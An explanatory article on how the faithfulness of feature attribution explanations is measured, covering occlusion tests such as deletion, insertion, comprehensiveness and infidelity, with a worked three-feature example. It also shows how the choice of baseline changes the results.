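# Measuring whether attribution explanations are faithful, and why the measures are costly, hard to optimise or dependent on experts

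## What is a faithful attribution, and why is there no answer key?

In machine learning, an attribution is a list of scores showing how much each part of a model's input mattered to one output. These parts are called features, and they can be pixels or patches in an image, words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a text, or columns in a table. Attributions are among the most popular tools in explainable AI, the field that studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 70.6% reported using feature attribution. An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model actually does with the input. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct scores.

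An attribution for a photograph is usually a heatmap laid over the picture, bright where the pixels have high scores. If a classifier labels the photograph "horse", most people would expect the bright area to cover the horse. For a text, the attribution is a ranking of words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it labelled 94% of unseen messages correctly. Their attribution method, LIME, hides random subsets of the words, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. On one message it gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. These scores may reflect the classifier rather than a fault in LIME. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so a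 classifier could do very well on this data by picking up such words. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

### How methods produce the scores

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. One of the numbers it produces is the target score, which the model assigns to the output being explained. The target score is usually the probability of the predicted class or the logit, the raw value from which the model computes that probability.

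Gradient-based methods calculate how steeply the target score would rise or fall if each input value changed by a tiny amount. Together these slopes are called the gradient, and a single backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the input, produces all of them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes heatmaps of this kind for image classifiers. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which overstates what the gradient shows. A large gradient shows that a small change to the pixel would move the score, but not how much of the present score depends on that pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that gradients can be close to zero precisely when a model is confident.

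Occlusion-based methods hide a feature, run the model again and record the drop in the target score. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write this as

$$e_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $f(x)$ is the score for the full input, $S_j$ is the feature or group of features to hide, and $e_j$ is the attribution it receives. A model that expects a complete image cannot take one with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. The filler is the baseline. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) it was a grey square, which covered one portion of the picture after another while the researchers watched the probability of the correct class. Other common baselines are black, a blurred copy of the image, the average value of a table column, or a special mask token in a text.

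Different attribution methods often disagree about the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). At least some of those rankings must be poor guides to any one fact about the model, and we can't tell which by looking at them.

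### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a developer trains a second program on reasons that people wrote, so that it can write reasons for a model's decisions. Its output will probably sound convincing, but nothing in the procedure ties it to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

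In one real case, the odd-looking map was the right one. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of model built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image patches. Both were accurate on horses. The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value back through a model and divides it among the inputs so that the shares add up to the output. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector model they highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and had gone unnoticed.

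Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the map by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score fell markedly, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". If another method had neatly outlined the horse and rider for that model, most viewers would have preferred that explanation, even though it would have been wrong.

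Even if people work better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the model's output.

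### Why nobody can look up the right scores

Image classification has an answer key because people can look at a photograph and label it "horse". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that attributions cannot have one. If people understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong, they would not need the explanations, and without that understanding they cannot produce correct examples to learn from. Taken literally, this is a little too strong. Suspecting that the Fisher vector model depended on the tag, and cutting the tag out of the picture, was enough to discover that it did, without understanding the whole model. But that check confirms only one fact about one conspicuous object, and does not give a correct score for each of the thousands of pixels in the picture.

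Expertise in the subject matter does not provide an answer key. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the process that generated the data and the behaviour of the model. In the first sense, the animal is what makes a picture a horse picture. In the second, the correct attribution covers whatever influenced the output, including a source tag. Faithfulness concerns the model's behaviour, which a zoologist has no special knowledge of.

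The correct attribution is unknown even to someone who can read every weight in the network and recompute every intermediate value, because the weights do not contain a rule for condensing all that arithmetic into one number per feature. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input on which it goes wrong. The sensible question is therefore how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

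Attribution has a more basic problem than lost detail, and it arises even in a model simple enough to write out in full. Suppose the input has three features. The target score is 0.2, plus 0.6 if feature 1, feature 2 or both are present, plus 0.1 if feature 3 is present. The full input scores 0.9 and an empty one scores 0.2. Features 1 and 2 duplicate each other, much as two copies of the source tag in opposite corners might. Here are three reasonable ways to say how important each feature is.

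| Meaning of "importance" | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when this feature alone disappears | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Rise in score when this feature alone joins an empty input | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average rise over every order of adding the features (the Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Feature 3 is the most important feature when importance is measured by removing each one, but the least important when it is measured by adding each one. Removing feature 1 has no effect while its duplicate, feature 2, is still present. The Shapley value, a rule that attribution methods borrow from game theory, splits the 0.6 evenly between the duplicates, and its scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs. None of these rows contains an error. Even though the model is completely known, it has no single correct attribution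 until someone decides what the scores are supposed to mean.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that an attribution does not specify how it should be interpreted. A reader can take a set of top-ranked features to mean "the output depends on these" or "these are enough to produce the output". In the three-feature model, feature 1 is enough to raise the score from 0.2 to 0.8, but the full score does not depend on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise find no formal gold-standard definition for feature-based explanations.

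Even the word "absent" is ambiguous. Sarpong and Commey describe one convention that replaces a missing feature with a reference value and another that averages the model's output over the feature's plausible values given the remaining features. In a table with columns for age and year of birth, hiding the age of an 80-year-old under the replacement convention might create a 40-year-old who was born 80 years ago. Under the averaging convention, the age stays at about 80 because it can be inferred from the year of birth. The two conventions agree in general only when the features are statistically independent, which pixels, words and personal records seldom are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

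Without an agreed standard, measures have multiplied. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, in 41 families. Faithfulness is the property that machine learning researchers most often say they test. Of the 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 56% claimed to evaluate it. (A language model read the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers.) Practice outside the papers is less rigorous. Of the 34 people in their survey, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

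### Who needs a test

A developer needs a faithful attribution to find a spurious cue, such as the source tag, and remove the right thing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any attributions, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow, which is a large change, though in a small sample. Because the researchers had planted the cue, they knew the attributions were correct, which a developer with an ordinary model would not know. An unfaithful attribution would have persuaded the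 students of something false, perhaps just as easily.

People can also miss problems when they inspect maps by eye. The neural network that seemed to recognise horses by sensible features also recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they went through its heatmaps by hand, and found it only when they grouped the maps automatically.

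A clinician, by contrast, uses attributions to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A map that highlights the lesion regardless of what the model used would falsely reassure the clinician when the model had relied on something else. A US lender that refuses a loan must list the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to match what the scoring model did.

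These users can tolerate different mistakes. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that a patient or loan applicant who acts on a list of features needs every item on it to make a difference, whereas a scientist looking for leads may accept some false ones, which domain knowledge will weed out, rather than miss a real one. A test that rewards short, safe lists would therefore suit the applicant but not the scientist.

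### Three burdens, as a claim to test

People often say that every measure of faithfulness takes a lot of computation, cannot be optimised directly, or depends on experts, and each complaint has some basis. The deletion and insertion scores, which *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) calls widely used, remove or restore features in order of importance and run the model again at every step. Putting the features in order requires sorting, which blocks the gradient that training would need, because a tiny change in the importance scores either leaves the order as it was or makes it jump. Comparing attributions with expert judgement takes qualified people's time, and it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness unless there is a separate reason to think the model works as the experts do.

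It is doubtful that every measure requires heavy computation, is hard to optimise and depends on experts. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the target score when the top-ranked features are removed. For one choice of how many features to remove, it takes two forward passes and no experts. Infidelity squares the difference between the output change that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs, so it has a usable gradient with respect to the attribution scores. Artificial tasks, in which researchers control what each part of the input contributes, can provide a reference answer without annotation. Each of these avoids at least one of the three problems, but it may do so by accepting a weaker test or a stronger assumption, which has to be checked for each measure.

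## How do tests that hide parts of the input score an attribution?

In a small occlusion test, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, and the model's "horse" score fell. Most measures of faithfulness automate this kind of test. A program hides some of the input features, runs the model again and checks whether the target score changed as the attribution implies. If the attribution is faithful, hiding features with high attribution scores should change the output more than hiding features with low ones.

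*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts ten tests that hide parts of the input into two groups. Six use only the order of the features, from most to least important. The other four use the scores themselves and check, for example, whether a feature scored 0.3 accounts for three times as much of the output as one scored 0.1.

Both kinds need notation for the model's output when part of the input is missing. Let $N$ be the set of all features. Sarpong and Commey write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present and the others take reference values (here, the baseline). In the previous section's three-feature model, with absent features set to zero, $v$ has only four possible values.

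| Features present | None | 3 only | 1, 2 or both | 3 together with 1, 2 or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score $v$ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every occlusion test on this model combines these four numbers. For a real photograph, the numbers would also depend on the baseline.

### Why researchers query the model

A heatmap can also be scored by whether it covers the object that people have outlined, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road is then correct, but it scores lower because the road lies outside the box around the car. It scores higher on an occlusion test, because hiding the road lowers the classifier's score for "car".

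Occlusion tests also need no labels. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) computes heatmaps for whichever class the model predicts, so its test works without knowledge of the correct class. The tester needs only the score the model returns for each input, not its weights or gradients, so the tests work even on commercial systems whose workings are secret.

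The evidence from these tests is indirect because it concerns altered inputs. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, think a model is unlikely to use the same reasoning for a sentence with missing words as for the complete sentence.

### Tests that use the order of the features

Bach, Binder and colleagues used an early version of this test, pixel flipping, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), which introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They flipped the two-state pixels of handwritten digits in order of their attribution scores and tracked the prediction. In one experiment, they computed which pixels of a handwritten 3 counted against its being an 8 and flipped the most negative ones first. Partway through, the classifier labelled the 3 as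 an 8. When they tried to turn a 4 into a 9 in the same way, they got a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the score for 9 rose only moderately.

A colour pixel has no opposite state. Samek and colleagues therefore extended the method to photographs by overwriting small regions with random colours. They divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, rank the regions by their heatmap scores and overwrite them one at a time, starting with the most important. After each step they run the classifier and record how far the target score has fallen from its original value. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If the regions come in the order $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_L$, then for one image

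$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\})\Big],$$

and the reported figure is the average over all images. Higher is better, because a good ranking makes the score fall early. The heatmap affects the result only through the order $\pi$.

In their main experiment, Samek and colleagues overwrote the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of each picture, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP heatmaps had the highest AOPC on all three. Plain gradient heatmaps had the lowest, and on the SUN397 collection they did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues explain that a gradient identifies pixels where a change in one particular direction would move the score, whereas their test overwrites regions with arbitrary values. Gradients may therefore have done badly because they measure something different from what the test measures, not because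 they were wrong. Several of the researchers had also developed LRP, but they point out that the test does not use LRP's rule for dividing up the output, so it does not favour LRP by construction.

Petsiuk and colleagues turned the procedure into a pair of scores that cover the whole image. For the deletion score, they remove pixels from most to least important until none are left, and take the area under the curve of the class probability. Lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy and restore the original pixels, again from most to least important, so higher is better. With $d$ features, the two scores are

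$$\text{Deletion}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(N \setminus \{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}), \qquad \text{Insertion}(\pi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v(\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k\}).$$

Petsiuk and colleagues also count the starting image as a point on each curve. For a given input, this shifts the score of every order by the same amount, so the best order stays the same. If the AOPC procedure runs until nothing is left of the input, it gives the same information as the deletion score, except that a higher AOPC corresponds to a lower deletion score.

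On photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, RISE, the attribution method introduced with these tests, had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727 with the ResNet50 network. LIME had 0.122 and 0.694. RISE runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the target score high. It therefore works in much the same way as the tests that evaluate it, which also measure the target score with parts of the image hidden.

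Deletion and insertion test opposite ends of the ranking. Deletion measures how quickly the target score falls without the top-ranked features, while insertion measures how high the score stays without the bottom-ranked ones. If both use the same baseline, the insertion curve for an order is the deletion curve for the reversed order, read backwards. In the three-feature model, deletion and insertion favour different orders.

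| Order | Score after each removal | Deletion (lower is better) | Score after each addition | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.467 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.833 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.867 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.700 |

Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so these three rows cover all six possible orders. The order 1, 3, 2 is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion.

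This happens because features 1 and 2 are redundant. Removing feature 1 has no effect while feature 2 is still there, so a good deletion order removes feature 2 immediately afterwards. When features are added to an empty input, feature 1 adds the whole 0.6 by itself and feature 2 then adds nothing. A good insertion order therefore adds feature 2 last.

We can confirm this by removing the redundancy. Suppose features 1 and 2 each add 0.3 independently, with the full score still 0.9 and the empty score still 0.2. The order 1, 2, 3 now has a deletion score of 0.367 and an insertion score of 0.733, and no order does better than it on either. Real inputs often contain redundancy, because neighbouring pixels and repeated words can carry overlapping information.

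Two papers that each propose an attribution method argue for preferring deletion when the deletion and insertion scores conflict. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps largely determine each score. In those steps, deletion tests images close to the original, while insertion tests images close to the baseline. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, which bring in more secondary information early on.

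These are sensible reasons, since the aim is to explain the output for the original image. Preferring deletion also favours the methods that the two papers propose. In *Look at the Variance!*, RISE had a higher insertion score than the new method in all four comparisons (0.546 against 0.370 in one), and the method in *Making Sense of Dependence* did best on deletion. Both scores may still be worth keeping, because in the three-feature model, the first step of the deletion test cannot distinguish feature 1 from a feature that the model ignores, whereas the first step of the insertion test shows that feature 1 is nearly enough by itself.

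### Tests on a selected set of features

People who use an attribution often look only at its top few features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, designed two measures for such a selection of words from a text, which they call a rationale. If $R$ is the set of selected features,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = v(N) - v(R).$$

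A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's output when the selected words are removed, and low sufficiency, which is the drop when only those words are kept. In the three-feature model, the two measures conflict for the same reason that deletion and insertion do.

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
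|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0 |

If an explanation may name only one feature, feature 3 is better on comprehensiveness and feature 1 is better on sufficiency. Feature 1 has a comprehensiveness of zero because its duplicate keeps the score at 0.9 when feature 1 is hidden. It does well on sufficiency because it raises the score to 0.8 on its own. In the version of the model without redundancy, feature 1 is better on both measures.

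Which features score best also depends on how many are selected. Feature 3 is the most comprehensive single feature, but the most comprehensive pair leaves it out. No ranking can score best on comprehensiveness at both sizes, because a ranking that starts with feature 3 must include it in the top two.

DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off for each data set at the average length of the passages that people had marked, so the test still depends on human labels. They then avoid choosing a single length by averaging the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This averaged version is close to the deletion and insertion tests. With the same baseline, averaging over every possible length would make comprehensiveness rank attributions exactly as deletion does, and sufficiency exactly as insertion does.

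In their results for a classifier of film reviews, the tests worked as intended. LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. They also tested attention weights, numbers inside a language model that control how strongly it draws on each word. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked, so a test based only on human agreement would have ranked it higher, but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129.

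Some scores are harder to interpret. On BoolQ, a data set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had a sufficiency of −0.154, which means that on average the model gave its answer a higher probability from the selected words alone than from the whole text. The rest of the passage may have counted against the answer, or the model may be overconfident on fragments, but the formula can't distinguish between these explanations.

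### What the order leaves out

Zhao and Aletras illustrate the main limitation of these tests with two imaginary attributions for a short film review. Both give their highest scores to "like" and "movie", but with different values and in a different order. A test that removes the top two words removes the same words in both cases, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are identical. Averaging over several lengths, or removing one feature at a time, would reveal the different order but not a difference in the values. An attribution of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 receives the same deletion score as one of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, although a reader would draw quite different conclusions from them. The order also does not show whether a bottom-ranked feature is unimportant or counts against the prediction.

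As a remedy, Zhao and Aletras propose hiding words partially. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Their version of sufficiency keeps each number with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, and their version of comprehensiveness deletes each number with that probability. Under comprehensiveness, a word with a score of 0.9 therefore loses 90% of its numbers on average, while a word with a score of 0.5 loses half, even if both are in the top two.

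They judged the change by how often each measure ranks the output of a real attribution method above random scores. The rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, but even the higher rates are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The comparison also assumes that the attribution methods are more faithful than random scores.

### Tests that use the values

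Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, began with a case in which removing pixels in ranked order did not show which of two attributions for a handwritten zero was better. One attribution came from hiding a single pixel at a time. The other came from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input. At first, the target score changed faster when they removed the pixels that single-pixel occlusion ranked highest, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that single-pixel occlusion better describes features in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures their joint effect.

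They proposed a property called sensitivity-n to separate the two cases. An attribution with scores $\phi_i$ satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus S).$$

The scores of any $n$ features must add up to the drop in the output when those features are removed together. Single-feature occlusion satisfies this condition for $n = 1$ by definition. Integrated gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features, because its scores add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output for the baseline.

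In the three-feature model, these requirements contradict one another. For $n = 1$, the scores must be 0, 0 and 0.1. For $n = 2$, hiding features 1 and 2 lowers the output by 0.6, while hiding either of them with feature 3 lowers it by 0.1. The only scores that fit are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, which give feature 3 a negative value even though it never lowers the output. For $n = 3$, the scores must add up to 0.7, but neither of these sets does. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they studied satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were. They explain that one number per feature is not enough to express interactions.

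They therefore measure how close an attribution comes to having the property. For each $n$, they hide 100 random sets of $n$ features and compute the Pearson correlation between the sum of the hidden features' scores and the observed drop. A correlation of 1 means the drops, plotted against the sums, lie on a rising straight line. In their experiments on images and text, single-feature occlusion did best for small sets and declined as $n$ grew, which matches the case of the handwritten zero. One shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods gave equivalent attributions for it, with correlations close to 1.

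Faithfulness correlation applies the same idea without making set size the object of study. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed it as one of three criteria for a good explanation, alongside low sensitivity and low complexity. In the formulation by Guo and colleagues, it is

$$\text{FC}(\phi) = \operatorname{corr}_{S \subseteq N}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\Big),$$

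where the correlation runs over all sets of features. A photograph has far too many sets for anyone to try them all, so testers have to sample.

Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. Yeh and colleagues introduced it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Shanklin and colleagues give the formula as

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

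Here $f$ is the target score, $x$ is the input and $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from $x$. The distribution $\mu$ sets how likely each change is, and may produce small amounts of noise everywhere or remove whole features. The product $\phi^\top I$ predicts the drop in the output by multiplying each attribution score by the change in its feature and adding up the results. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the squared error of this prediction over many changes, so lower infidelity is better. Because of the multiplication, the scores must be in units of output per unit of input, whereas sensitivity-n requires scores in units of output.

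In the three-feature model, the two units are the same if each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The next table shows the results of the value-based tests for the three attributions from the previous section and for one that gives every feature a score of zero. In the last two columns, all eight possible sets of hidden features are equally likely.

| Attribution (features 1, 2, 3) | Correlation, n = 1 | Correlation, n = 2 | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity (lower is better) |
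|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when removed alone: 0, 0, 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Rise when added alone: 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Shapley value: 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.045 |
| All zero: 0, 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.11 |

The first two columns show the same reversal as the order-based tests, in its most extreme form. When the tester hides one feature at a time, only hiding feature 3 changes the output, so an attribution that scores features 1 and 2 equally and feature 3 lower has a perfect negative correlation. When the tester hides pairs, hiding both duplicates, features 1 and 2, changes the output by far the most, and the correlations change sign. Reporting sensitivity-n at only one set size could therefore support either conclusion, depending on the size.

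### What the values leave out

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though the attribution would then assign ten times as much influence to each feature. If all the hidden sets have the same size, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation either. This is why "rise when added alone" matches the Shapley value on faithfulness correlation to two decimal places, despite giving the duplicates twice as much credit.

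Infidelity penalises an attribution for having the wrong scale, sometimes so heavily that it obscures whether the features are ranked correctly. In the table, "rise when added alone" correctly identifies the two features that can raise the score most, but its infidelity of 0.27 is worse than the 0.11 of an attribution that gives no feature any importance. That result would mislead someone who wants only a ranking.

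A measure's name does not always show whether it uses correlation or squared error. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, groups sensitivity-n, faithfulness correlation and infidelity together because all three compare an attribution with the model's response to altered inputs. It lists infidelity under mean squared error, but Guo and colleagues use the name for a correlation between −1 and 1, where higher is better. In the three-feature model, the original squared-error version scores "drop when removed alone" better than "rise when added alone", while a correlation over all sets scores it much worse. Two papers that report "infidelity" may therefore be using measures that rank the same attributions differently.

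A poor result on a value-based test also has two possible causes, a bad attribution or interactions in the model that no list of scores can express. In the redundant model, the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their infidelity is 0.045, and no other three scores would reduce it to zero. The Shapley values are the same in the version where features 1 and 2 each add 0.3 independently, but there their infidelity is zero. A tester who did not know the model's formula would see the error but not know how much of it a better attribution could remove.

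Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Guo and colleagues, however, prove that one attribution can be optimal on all ten of their metrics at once, provided that some attribution gives the best possible correlation for every collection of hidden sets. Their proof shows that, under this condition, hiding a set with a larger total score never causes a smaller change in the output.

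The three-feature model cannot meet that requirement. Hiding feature 3 changes the output more than hiding feature 1, so feature 3 needs the higher score. But hiding features 1 and 2 changes the output more than hiding features 2 and 3, so feature 1 needs the higher score. The theorem therefore does not apply to this model. Its conclusion also fails, because the deletion and insertion table shows that no order is best on both tests.

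## How much does the result depend on what replaces the hidden parts?

In the three-feature model, hiding a feature meant setting it to zero, so everyone who ran a test on it would get the same numbers. For a photograph, the tester has to choose a baseline, the values that replace the hidden pixels, and this choice can determine which attribution method scores best. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that scores change greatly depending on whether hidden pixels are replaced with zeros or random noise.

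### Two ways a replacement can mislead

An ideal replacement would remove the information in a feature and have no other effect. Real replacements fall short in two ways. The altered image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, so the target score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the hidden pixels mattered. This can make a bad attribution look good. The replacement may also leave the hidden information readable, so the score stays high even when the attribution identified the right pixels, which can make a good attribution look bad.

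Gevaert and colleagues consider three common fillers, and those that remove more information also add more artefacts. The average colour of the data set barely changes pixels that were already close to it, and a large patch of it preserves some of the spatial layout. It also creates sharp edges that photographs don't normally contain. Random noise destroys more of the layout but adds even more artefacts. Blur adds fewer, but a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog. To limit the artefacts, Gevaert and colleagues hide at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test. This keeps the altered images fairly close to the originals, but the test gives little information about the order of the other 85%.

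The shape of the mask can also reveal what it hides. If an attribution picks out exactly the pixels of a pair of sunglasses and the tester paints them grey, the result is a grey silhouette of sunglasses. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested whether classifiers use such silhouettes by comparing masks in the shape of the object with "broken" masks, whose shape should carry little useful signal. For classes with a distinctive outline, such as sunglasses and obelisks, hiding the object in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than layer masking, which also masks the network's intermediate calculations, apparently because the classifiers were still using the outline.

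*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes this leak in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(x';C) = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{from the visible features}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{from the mask}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mask information not visible in } x'}.$$

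The tester wants to measure the first term but observes only the total. With a flat grey filler, the missing pixels are usually easy to identify, so the altered image reveals the mask and the last term is zero. All the information the mask carries about the class then counts towards the result. A filler that blends in with its surroundings makes the mask harder to recover, which increases the last term and cancels part of the mask's contribution.

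That paper introduced ROAD, a test that uses this kind of filler, and some researchers now report it alongside the standard scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) does so because the pattern of removed pixels can leak information. In the version of the test that removes the most important pixels first, the paper's method scored best on one of three classifiers and was within about 0.001 to 0.003 of a rival on the other two. The standard deviation across random seeds was as high as 0.003, so the test hardly separates the two methods on those two classifiers.

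### Eleven baselines for one network

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven baselines on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, keeping the network and the attributions fixed. Some baselines replaced pixels with noise or a single colour, such as black or the average colour of the data set. Others shuffled pixels within the image or scrambled its frequency components. The insertion results cover 14,000 explanations, and the deletion results cover more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images.

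The deletion rankings changed considerably with the baseline. Picard and colleagues point out that someone could therefore pick a baseline that favours a particular method. The insertion rankings were much steadier, but the researchers argue that this stability has a bad cause, so it may not be a reason to prefer insertion.

To show this, they measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and the nearest representation of a training image. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of filler, which is extremely unusual by this measure. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from steps where it was in distribution. Insertion therefore favours attributions that bring the image back into distribution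 fastest, which may have little to do with why the network classified the original photograph as it did.

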